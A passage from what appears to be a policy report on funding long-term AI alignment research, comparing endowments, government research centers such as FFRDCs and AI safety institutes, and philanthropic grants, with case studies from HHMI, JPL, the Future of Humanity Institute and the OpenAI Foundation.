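An endowment that pays out $50 million a year for ten years and earns 4% a year needs about $406 million up front, less than a third of the cost of a permanent endowment.

Investments don't return 4% every year, so an institute also needs a rule for bad years. If the $1.25 billion fund loses a quarter of its value, 4% of what remains pays for only 37 researchers. If the institute instead spends 4% of the fund's average value over three years, it can keep 45 researchers for now. That spending is 4.9% of the remaining fund, and the institute will have to make further cuts if the market doesn't recover.

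### If compute costs keep rising

Both plans assume that a researcher costs the same every year after inflation, which is unrealistic for a team that has to study the newest models. Suppose half of the $1 million per researcher pays for compute, and the cost of the compute each researcher needs doubles every two years.

| | Steady costs | Compute costs double every two years |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 billion endowment | Lasts indefinitely | Runs out in year ten |
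| $406 million spend-down fund | Lasts ten years | Runs out in year six |
| Needed for ten full years | $406 million | $1.58 billion |

No endowment could meet these costs forever, because they grow much faster than its investments. The institute could preserve its capital by holding spending at $50 million, but by year nine each researcher would cost $8.5 million, so it could afford only about six.

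Doubling every two years is slow compared with AI companies' own compute spending, which has recently grown threefold a year or more. But the price of a given calculation tends to fall, so compute may get cheaper for a team that can answer its question on small models. A donor should therefore find out which models the research requires before deciding how much to give. If it requires the newest ones, a long-term contract for chips and model access may be worth more than a larger endowment.

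Shares in chip makers and AI developers offer a partial hedge, since they would probably rise along with demand for compute. But an institute that holds a lot of them could lose much of its salary money in a crash.

### When to spend the money down

If spent down over ten years, $1.25 billion could pay for about 154 researchers at steady costs, compared with 50 if it were a permanent endowment. A donor who expects the important alignment questions to be settled, for better or worse, within a decade should prefer the spend-down fund. A permanent endowment makes more sense if the donor thinks the questions will remain open longer, or wants an institute that can take up problems nobody has thought of yet.

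The main objection to spending quickly is that good researchers and people who can judge their work are scarce. The forum post *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the OpenAI Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars a year because it expects advanced AI soon. One reader replied that experienced funders took years to learn to give away $1 billion a year, and worried that billions for AI safety would attract fraud and mediocre research. The post's author thought global health charities could absorb much more money, but conceded that giving well was harder in AI safety.

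That exchange is a reason for a fund to spend as fast as it can hire good researchers, but not to preserve its capital forever. The fund could plan to close after ten years and let its board extend the deadline if suitable researchers prove hard to find.

Spend-down funds have trouble in their last years, when staff start looking for other jobs. The eighteen-month taper described earlier would cost this institute $50 million, so the board should set that sum aside at the start. Atlantic Philanthropies gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, which shows that a large funder can carry out a planned closure, but an institute with its own laboratories and staff has more to wind up than a grant maker does.

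### The Institute for Advanced Study

The siblings Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld sold their department store in 1929, shortly before the stock market crashed. The next year they gave $5 million to found the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. A 4% payout would have provided $200,000 a year, enough to pay a few professors very well.

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, opened it during the Depression with only mathematics, which needs little equipment. He added other schools two years later. The founders kept giving money and left the institute most of their estates, so its early survival is weak evidence that a fixed endowment can last through an economic downturn.

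The professors had no students to teach and no product to deliver. John von Neumann used this freedom to build a computer at the institute from the mid-1940s, with some of the institute's money and larger sums from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission. The team published its designs, and laboratories elsewhere built machines based on them. But some colleagues thought engineering had no place at the institute. After von Neumann died in 1957, the institute ended the project and handed the machine to Princeton University. The endowment protected the institute but not a program that had lost its leader and that the rest of the faculty didn't want.

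Another danger of this kind of independence, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, is that people with no classes to teach and little contact with experiments have nothing to fall back on when they run out of ideas. An alignment institute would face the same risk if its researchers rarely worked with current models.

### Howard Hughes and Janelia

Howard Hughes founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in 1953 and endowed it with the stock of a single company, the military contractor Hughes Aircraft. He was the only trustee, and for decades the institute spent little compared with what the company was worth. Hughes died in 1976, but a Delaware court did not appoint new trustees until 1984. They sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors in 1985 for about $5 billion, partly in General Motors stock, and HHMI became one of the world's largest private funders of biomedical research.

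HHMI's legal status as a medical research organization also requires it to spend at least 3.5% of its endowment a year on research. This stops trustees from saving the money indefinitely, but the fund can still last if real returns are 3.5% or more.

The 2008 financial crisis cut HHMI's endowment by billions of dollars. HHMI still appointed 50 early-career scientists in March 2009, near the bottom of the market, and committed more than $200 million to them over six years. A diversified fund that pays out less than 5% a year can do this because it doesn't have to sell much while prices are low.

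In 2006 HHMI opened its own laboratory, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, which borrowed ideas from Bell Labs. Scientists worked in small groups without tenure, and HHMI paid their costs so that they didn't have to apply for grants. Janelia's initial aims were to understand how circuits of neurons process information and to build better imaging tools. In 2020 one of its teams, working with Google, published a map of about 25,000 neurons in the fruit fly's brain and the connections between them. The map took roughly a decade, and few university laboratories could have kept a team on it for so long.

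About ten years after it opened, Janelia narrowed its neuroscience to the mechanisms of cognition, and it later added a program on the physiology of cells. It planned for such programs to last about 15 years. In 2024 HHMI announced it would spend $500 million over ten years on AI for biology, in an effort centered on Janelia.

Janelia's scientists could therefore still face a change of direction, but the planned terms were far longer than a company's budget cycle. Fifteen years is probably too long for an alignment program. A published term of five to seven years, after which the institute must choose its subject again, would give researchers similar notice and reduce the danger Feynman described.

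HHMI has also ended a commitment early. In February 2025 it closed a $60 million program that was helping colleges make science teaching more inclusive, a few weeks after the new US administration began attacking diversity programs. An endowment removes the need to please a funder, but trustees can still respond to political pressure or change their minds, so researchers at an endowed institute need written terms just as grantees do.

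### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including risks from advanced AI. In 2018 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the institute of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring.

The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its appointments. According to the institute's account, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on April 16, 2024. Nick Bostrom, its director, called this "death by bureaucracy". Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how it organizes research.

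Much of the detail comes from the institute's side. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for many years, recalled that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into a usable account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The freeze began more than two years before the January 2023 controversy over an old email of Bostrom's.

More money would not have solved this problem. A donor can't make a university issue an employment contract, and a grant conditional on hiring is useless during a hiring freeze. If Oxford had held an endowment for the institute, the faculty could still have let the contracts lapse.

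The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had been part of the institute, became an independent nonprofit in 2021 and kept operating after the institute closed. The Institute for Advanced Study also spent its first years in rooms at Princeton University, but it had its own trustees, money and employees, and moved into its own building in 1939. A new alignment institute can do the same by employing its own staff and renting space from a university or sharing appointments with it. Its agreement with the university should let it leave with its people, data and name.

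### What the OpenAI Foundation owns

The OpenAI Foundation has enough wealth on paper to endow any alignment program proposed so far. In its tax filing, it valued its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. About $140.2 billion of this was equity, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The $1.25 billion endowment in the example would take less than 1% of the total.

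The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation started the year with about $14 million and gained its stake only in October. In 2024 the nonprofit employed one person, according to OpenAI's tax return for that year.

Most large private foundations in the United States must pay out 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains. HHMI's 3.5% rule doesn't apply to it either.

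### What it has funded

Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grant money went to alignment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes grants to 208 community groups for purposes such as job training and AI literacy. These grants made up nearly all of the year's total.

In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. This includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. The Foundation has given no deadline for the $25 billion. These are its larger announcements since then:

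| 2026 | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April | Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| May | Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| June | AI resilience, including model safety | More than $130 million |
| September | Public health data | More than $125 million |
| October | 163 community nonprofits | $50 million |

*OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports the first two amounts, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports the health data grants. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the October grants. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. So the Foundation has met its one-year target early, at least in commitments.

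The share for alignment research is not public. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the resilience program into biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Model safety covers independent testing and public infrastructure as well as "alignment science". If model safety received a quarter of the $130 million, that money would run the 50-researcher institute for about eight months, but long-horizon work would presumably get only part of it.

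The true figure could be higher. The grants in the table add up to about $655 million, so the Foundation has approved some $345 million more, part of which may be for alignment. But none of the ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's website in early November announced grants for model safety. Business Today (2026) reported that a separate $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, came from OpenAI itself.

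Some of the delay is probably practical. In August, the OpenAI Foundation described its team as still small and was hiring for more than 20 posts.

### What lets or stops it from diversifying

Nearly all the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. If OpenAI's shares halved, the Foundation's equity would lose about $70 billion, and its rights to more shares would lose value too. The same slump could lead OpenAI's managers to cut the company's alignment teams, so the Foundation would have less to give just when researchers needed another sponsor. A slump is a current concern because OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and quarterly performance was almost 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

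Other donors may not be able to fill the gap, because many of them are exposed to the same companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of philanthropic money for the field depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which depended on the exchange's founders, left grantees without money they had been promised.

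More than 60 organizations in a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI want the Foundation to diversify its investments in case AI valuations fall. Private foundations generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock for long, but that rule doesn't cover public charities. State law usually requires charities to diversify unless special circumstances justify an exception. The Foundation could argue that it holds the shares to guide OpenAI's mission and not just as an investment.

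The OpenAI Foundation could probably sell a small part of its 26% stake without losing control of OpenAI. A 26% stake would not by itself let the foundation choose every director, so its control probably doesn't depend on the size of the stake.

Finding buyers is harder while OpenAI remains private. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that in August OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. It isn't publicly clear whether the Foundation could take part in such a sale, and selling the entire $7 billion would have used only 5% of its equity at the end of 2025. A listing would create many more buyers, although a very large sale could still push down the price.

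The Foundation's directors may also not want to sell its shares. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the link to OpenAI as an advantage, because the company's success gives the Foundation more to spend. If the Foundation sells early and the shares keep rising, it misses those gains. But the two boards overlap, and a large sale might suggest to investors that insiders had doubts, so the directors' duties to the company and the charity could conflict.

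Supporters of the arrangement can point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and has long funded research on a large scale. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy reply that the Danish foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants. Novo Nordisk also pays dividends, which give the foundation cash without it having to sell shares. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends while it is spending heavily on data centers. The Danish foundation is still exposed to one company, whose shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025.

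The Foundation could protect alignment research by diversifying only a small part of its wealth. It could sell $1.25 billion of shares in one of OpenAI's buybacks, if the company allowed it, and give the money to a separate institute with its own trustees. If the institute held a broad mix of investments, a later fall in OpenAI's value would not affect its salaries. That protection is worth the growth the Foundation would give up on less than 1% of its assets.

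Compute would remain a problem. The OpenAI Foundation is exploring whether to buy or rent computing power for itself and its grantees, and is planning for possible shortages, according to its job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Resources*. The job also includes securing model access from OpenAI. An institute that relied on this access could pay its researchers even if OpenAI's share price fell, but OpenAI could still interrupt their experiments. The institute should ask for model access guaranteed for the length of its research program, and for some computing power from a supplier that OpenAI doesn't control.

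## Setting up a government-funded research center

A government can afford a research center more easily than almost any donor can, and a fall in one company's share price won't wipe out the center's funding. A government center may also get access to private models that an independent institute would have to ask for. But governments change leaders and priorities, and legislatures often approve spending only a year at a time. Several countries have tried to protect research by giving a center some independence from ministers or promising it funding for more than a year.

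### The American FFRDC model

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research center that an outside organization runs under a long-term agreement with a US government agency. Agencies use FFRDCs for long-term needs that their own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The current rules are in *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing regulations. According to the law firm Schwabe, agencies are using the new text while the government turns it into formal rules.

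The agency, known as the sponsor, funds and oversees the center. A university, a nonprofit or a company runs it and employs the researchers, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them. The sponsoring agreement can last at most five years, and each renewal can add up to five more. Before renewing, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and how well the center has kept its expertise and independence. A sponsor that decides to withdraw must give other agencies that use the center a chance to take over as sponsor. If none does, the government phases the center out.

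An FFRDC gets special access to government employees, facilities and data, including suppliers' confidential information. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and can't compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. Other agencies may hire it only for work that the private sector can't provide. These limits make the access possible, because a company would be unlikely to show its designs to a laboratory that might later bid against it.

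The rules encourage long relationships between a center and its sponsor because continuity attracts good people. They are much vaguer about money, requiring the sponsor to maintain "reasonable continuity" in its support only so far as this is consistent with its needs.

### How Lincoln Laboratory keeps its experts

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to design an air-defense system for the United States. The Defense Department sponsors the laboratory. By 1958 the design was ready to install, but MIT did not want to manage such a large engineering project. Several hundred of the laboratory's staff moved to a new nonprofit, MITRE, which took over the job. Lincoln could then return to research instead of maintaining the system it had designed.

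Since the early 1960s, Lincoln's staff have also worked on the radars at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, where the United States tests missiles and tracks satellites. Few people know how to interpret these radars' signals, and important tests can be far apart. A company paid per test would struggle to keep these experts between tests, but Lincoln can keep them on salary and have them train their successors. An alignment center would have a similar problem if its experts were most useful just after each new model appeared.

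The legal form may not explain Lincoln's record, because the laboratory also had MIT's reputation and generous Cold War budgets. It also has several customers, so a cut by one agency seldom threatens all of its work. For example, it has worked on air traffic control for the Federal Aviation Administration since the 1970s.

The history of RAND, which runs several FFRDCs, shows why the choice of operator matters. RAND began in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Other manufacturers had reason to suspect that its advice to the Air Force would favor Douglas, and in 1948 it became an independent nonprofit. If an AI developer ran an alignment center, its competitors would have similar reason to suspect bias and would be reluctant to share their models.

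### The layoffs at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds and operates robotic spacecraft for NASA, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). Caltech's contract is up for renewal every five years. The Planetary Society's *JPL at 90* reports that every renewal was automatic until 2026, when NASA opened the contract to competition for the first time. Texas A&M University has submitted a bid.

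JPL laid off about 530 employees, or 8% of its staff, in February 2024, even though it has had the same operator for ninety years. BGR's *NASA's Jet Propulsion Lab Is Laying Off Over 500 Employees* (2025) attributes the layoffs partly to Congress's failure to pass a budget for the fiscal year that had begun the previous October, and partly to uncertainty about Mars Sample Return, a mission to bring Martian rocks to Earth. The Senate had proposed $300 million for the mission and the House $949 million. NASA told JPL to plan for the lower figure, which was 63% less than the year before. A month after the layoffs, Congress passed a NASA budget that allowed the agency to spend more than $300 million on the mission.

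In November 2024 JPL cut about 325 more people, or 5%, to meet its 2025 budget allocation, according to JPL (2024). In October 2025 it laid off 550, roughly 11% of those who remained, as Eos reported. These percentages imply that JPL had about 6,600 employees at the start of 2024 and about 4,450 after the third round. Layoffs account for about 1,400 of the roughly 2,150 people who left. The others presumably resigned or retired, and JPL did not replace them.

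JPL's director, Dave Gallagher, said the 2025 layoffs would create a leaner laboratory and were unrelated to the government shutdown that month, according to Physics World (2025). The California Tech's *Further JPL Layoffs Amid Continued NASA Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the White House had proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24%. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026. It isn't clear how much the proposal influenced Gallagher, but a manager who must plan before Congress votes may cut staff because of a budget that never becomes law.

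A reserve would help a center get through a funding gap. The FFRDC rules already require the sponsoring agreement to specify how a center may use any money it retains. If an alignment center spends $50 million a year, half of it on salaries, a reserve of $12.5 million would cover six months' pay. JPL could have waited for Congress to set its budget in 2024 with a reserve of much less than six months' salaries, though it might still have had to shrink afterward. A reserve can't replace money that Congress refuses year after year. If the chance of a severe cut is 10% each year, a center has a 59% chance of getting through a five-year agreement without one.

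### Longer promises in Britain and Germany

Some European institutions have promises that cover more than the agreement to keep working together.

| Institution | Approximate budget | Promise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory | Over $1 billion a year | Agreement of up to five years | Congress votes on the money every year |
| Laboratory of Molecular Biology | Tens of millions of pounds a year | Block funding, reviewed every five years | Its funder's own budget may fall |
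| Max Planck Society | About €2 billion a year | 3% more every year from 2021 to 2030 | Inflation, or a parliament that withholds approval |
| ARIA | £800 million for its first years | Ministers can't dissolve it before 2032 | Ministers decide how much to give it |

The Medical Research Council, a public funder, gives the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge block funding, a multi-year sum that the laboratory divides among its own researchers. In 1975 Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin used an electron microscope to determine the rough shape of a protein in a cell membrane. Henderson spent much of the next 15 years improving the method, and in 1990 he published a structure detailed enough to locate the protein's atoms. That work contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2017. The laboratory went through about three funding reviews between 1975 and 1990, and at each one Henderson's group had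 improved the technique but did not yet have the detailed structure it wanted.

Scientists at the laboratory have won about a dozen Nobel Prizes, though the laboratory, like the Howard Hughes institute, has also been unusually good at choosing people. The Medical Research Council now offers some new university centers even longer terms, with up to £50 million each over 14 years and a review halfway through.

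Germany's Max Planck Society runs about 85 institutes. The federal government pays half of its basic funding and the 16 states pay the other half. Their current agreement lasts ten years, longer than two full terms of the federal parliament. Neither side can easily back out without a public argument with the other, a protection that a single sponsor can't provide. But the agreement's promised increase of 3% a year isn't adjusted for inflation. German consumer prices rose about 13% over 2022 and 2023, while the promised funding rose about 6%, so it lost around 6% of its purchasing power.

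Max Planck directors normally keep their posts until retirement, when the society can close the department and start on a new subject. This prevents permanent stagnation, but a director appointed at 45 may run a department for more than 20 years, even longer than Janelia's 15-year programs.

The British Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 to fund ambitious research that is likely to fail. Its founding law lets a minister dissolve the agency by regulation, with Parliament's approval, but not before February 2032, ten years after the law took effect. Until then, abolishing ARIA would require a new act of Parliament. Passing one takes time and invites opposition, whereas a minister can close an ordinary unit of a department without legislation.

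The law doesn't require the government to give ARIA any particular amount, so ministers could severely cut the agency's funding without abolishing it. The law also doesn't protect individual programs. ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave, but the agency's managers can still redirect that work. A law protecting a long-horizon program would have to name the program and include provisions for its funding.

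### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NIH grant terminations described earlier showed that an agency could end a five-year grant by email. The White House also asked Congress to cut the NIH's 2026 budget by about 40% and the National Science Foundation's by more than half. Congress kept both budgets close to their earlier levels, but the agencies still decided which researchers lost their funding. The totals may also fall. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's senior science official expects overall federal research funding to decline in 2027.

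Courts restored many terminated grants, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court made this harder. It voted five to four to let the NIH stop paying for terminated grants while the lawsuit continued, and indicated that researchers should take such disputes to a court that handles claims for money. That court can award damages but generally can't order an agency to resume a project. The same month, the president told agencies to add grant terms that let them end an award when it no longer fits their priorities.

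Research inside government agencies has proved easy to reorganize. The Environmental Protection Agency abolished its independent research office in 2025 and replaced it with a unit inside the administrator's own office. An EPA official said the administration's priorities swayed the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). The government also gutted the office that produces the National Climate Assessment, then rebuilt it under a critic of mainstream climate science (Waldman, 2026, *The administration has a new climate change office*). NASA employees said abrupt relocations had left them without equipment and colleagues they needed to build spacecraft (Eisner, 2026, *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*).

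The most worrying case for anyone planning a new center is Natcast, a nonprofit that the Commerce Department chose to run a national center for semiconductor research. In 2022 Congress provided several years of research money at once, and the department promised Natcast up to $7.4 billion of it. In August 2025 a new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took the money back. The administration argued that its predecessor had no legal authority to set up the nonprofit. The semiconductor center had an outside operator, as JPL did, and multi-year money, which JPL lacked, but Natcast still lost nearly everything. Its founders might have had a stronger case if the 2022 law had named the organization and authorized its creation.

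### The British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Neither institute has a founding law like ARIA's.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A very small staff, with recent departures |
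| Earlier names | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Leadership | Two directors | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Legal footing | Part of the science department | Part of a Commerce Department agency |

The US figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. At the $1 million per researcher assumed for the endowed institute, $10 million would pay for ten people. The extra British money announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is 12 times the US center's annual budget, even before converting pounds to dollars.

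Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). The institute has continued to study whether people could lose control of AI systems, and it runs the Alignment Project for outside researchers. The renaming seems to have done little harm to alignment research so far, but no law would have stopped ministers from going further.

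Kyle said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make the institute an independent body. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parliament could establish the institute in law, give it a research mission and protect it from early closure without giving it power over any company, but the minister treated a law as a way to turn the institute into a regulator.

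The institute's access to models is better than its legal position. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organizations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. But another speaker in the same debate said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to non-US citizens. The US government can cut off a British center's access to the American models it depends on, even if Parliament protects the center's budget.

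The American center has been much less stable. The Trump administration shifted the center's emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has filled in since. By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

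The center is also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports a plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the center. An official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being nearer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, but a center whose importance depends on the president's interest is poorly suited to research that will take five years.

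Congress may make the center more secure. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write it into law, under a fourth name, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

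Authorizing money only permits Congress to provide it later. A 2022 law authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for 2024, but Congress provided about $9.1 billion. If the AI center received the same proportion, it would get under $12 million a year. The bill would mainly help by making the center harder to close.

### Pay, hiring and secrecy

The maximum US civil service salary for most professional jobs is a little below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Senior researchers at AI companies can earn several times as much. Some people will accept less to do public work, particularly if they can study unreleased models, but a center can't rely on that for every post. FFRDCs have an advantage because their operators set salaries. The government limits how much of each employee's pay it will reimburse, but the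 limit is above $600,000.

Government hiring is also slow. US agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a security clearance can add many months. The Trump administration also froze most civilian hiring on its first day, in January 2025. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the AI center could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew that one too.

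A government center needs a publication rule like the one suggested for company teams, because alignment research is of little use if AI developers can't read the results. The American center has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Even ARIA, which publishes a lot, is exempt from Britain's freedom of information law. A government center does have more reason for secrecy than most research groups, since companies may share an unreleased model only with people who have clearances, and a description of how a model could help build a weapon shouldn't be public.

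Political direction is harder to object to, since voters elect governments partly to decide how to spend public money. A new administration should be able to choose new research programs, but it does damage if it can abandon existing ones immediately, before anyone has weighed the harm of losing a team that took years to assemble. Fixed terms with a taper leave the final decision with elected officials but slow it down.

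### Designing a center for alignment research

Proposals in Congress have mostly involved the Energy Department's national laboratories, nearly all of which are FFRDCs. The Department of Energy AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have funded AI research there, including work on AI's risks, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the department run a program to test advanced AI systems. Neither bill proposed a laboratory devoted to long-horizon alignment research.

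A new FFRDC would take time to set up. The sponsor has to show that existing organizations can't do the work, publish a notice at least 90 days before acting, and have enough expertise of its own to judge the results. If choosing an operator takes nine months and hiring most of the staff takes another nine, a five-year agreement would leave three and a half years for research. That is a serious drawback if advanced AI may arrive soon.

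Adding a division to an existing center would be faster than creating a new one, provided the work fits that center's stated purpose. NIST already sponsors a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for cybersecurity, which MITRE has run since 2014. The host's managers might cut or reorganize the division, as companies have done with their safety teams, so the sponsoring agreement should name the division and fix its staff and term.

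Whichever route it chose, Congress could reduce the danger of another Natcast by explicitly authorizing the center and its operator. It could also provide the first three years' funding at once, so that a late budget didn't cause layoffs. A second sponsoring agency would help protect the center if one department were reorganized, but would help less after a change of administration, because both agencies answer to the same president. Private funding for a minority of the posts would help in that case, if the donor had no stake in an AI company.

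An FFRDC's special access covers the government's own data and its suppliers' data, which would not automatically include AI models. A developer that sells nothing to the government isn't a supplier, and even a supplier might have agreed to provide only the finished product. Alignment researchers often need to examine a model's internal activity or compare versions from different stages of training. When the government buys AI services, it could require each developer to let the center study specified models in these ways for the length of the contract. Britain can't rely on the same bargaining power with American companies. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so much of what the lab can do will depend on those companies.

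## Supporting independent groups with grants, compute and model access

Alignment researchers outside companies and government usually work at nonprofits or universities and depend on grants. Their largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### Who pays, and for how long

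In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts it on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares it with other donors:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
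|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. Based on these figures and those for several smaller donors, Coefficient's share of the total would fall from a little over 70% to about 56%.

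Donors with different names may also share a source of money. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets its initial money partly from Moskovitz and partly from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A research group with grants from Coefficient and Lightcone Commons therefore has two funders that both get money from Moskovitz.

Coefficient's grants have grown faster in size than in length. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to get over $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI is to get $68 million for three years. *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A group with a two-year grant has to start arguing for renewal after about a year.

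Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and compute needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though the group hopes to add others. The announcement gives no end date for the grant, so anyone thinking of joining should ask for one.

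FAR.AI is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its five principal supporters, including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, and presents having several funders as protection against changes in funding. It doesn't give each donor's share. If Coefficient provided 80% of the money, the other four probably couldn't keep the group going at its current size.

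Neither group's announcement mentions a reserve, and rapid growth makes one more important. FAR.AI planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If a group with 12 months of savings doubles its spending, those savings last six months. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to spend more, so it should also help them build their reserves.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

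The FTX Future Fund was briefly one of the field's largest donors. It opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million in grants that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI.

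FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

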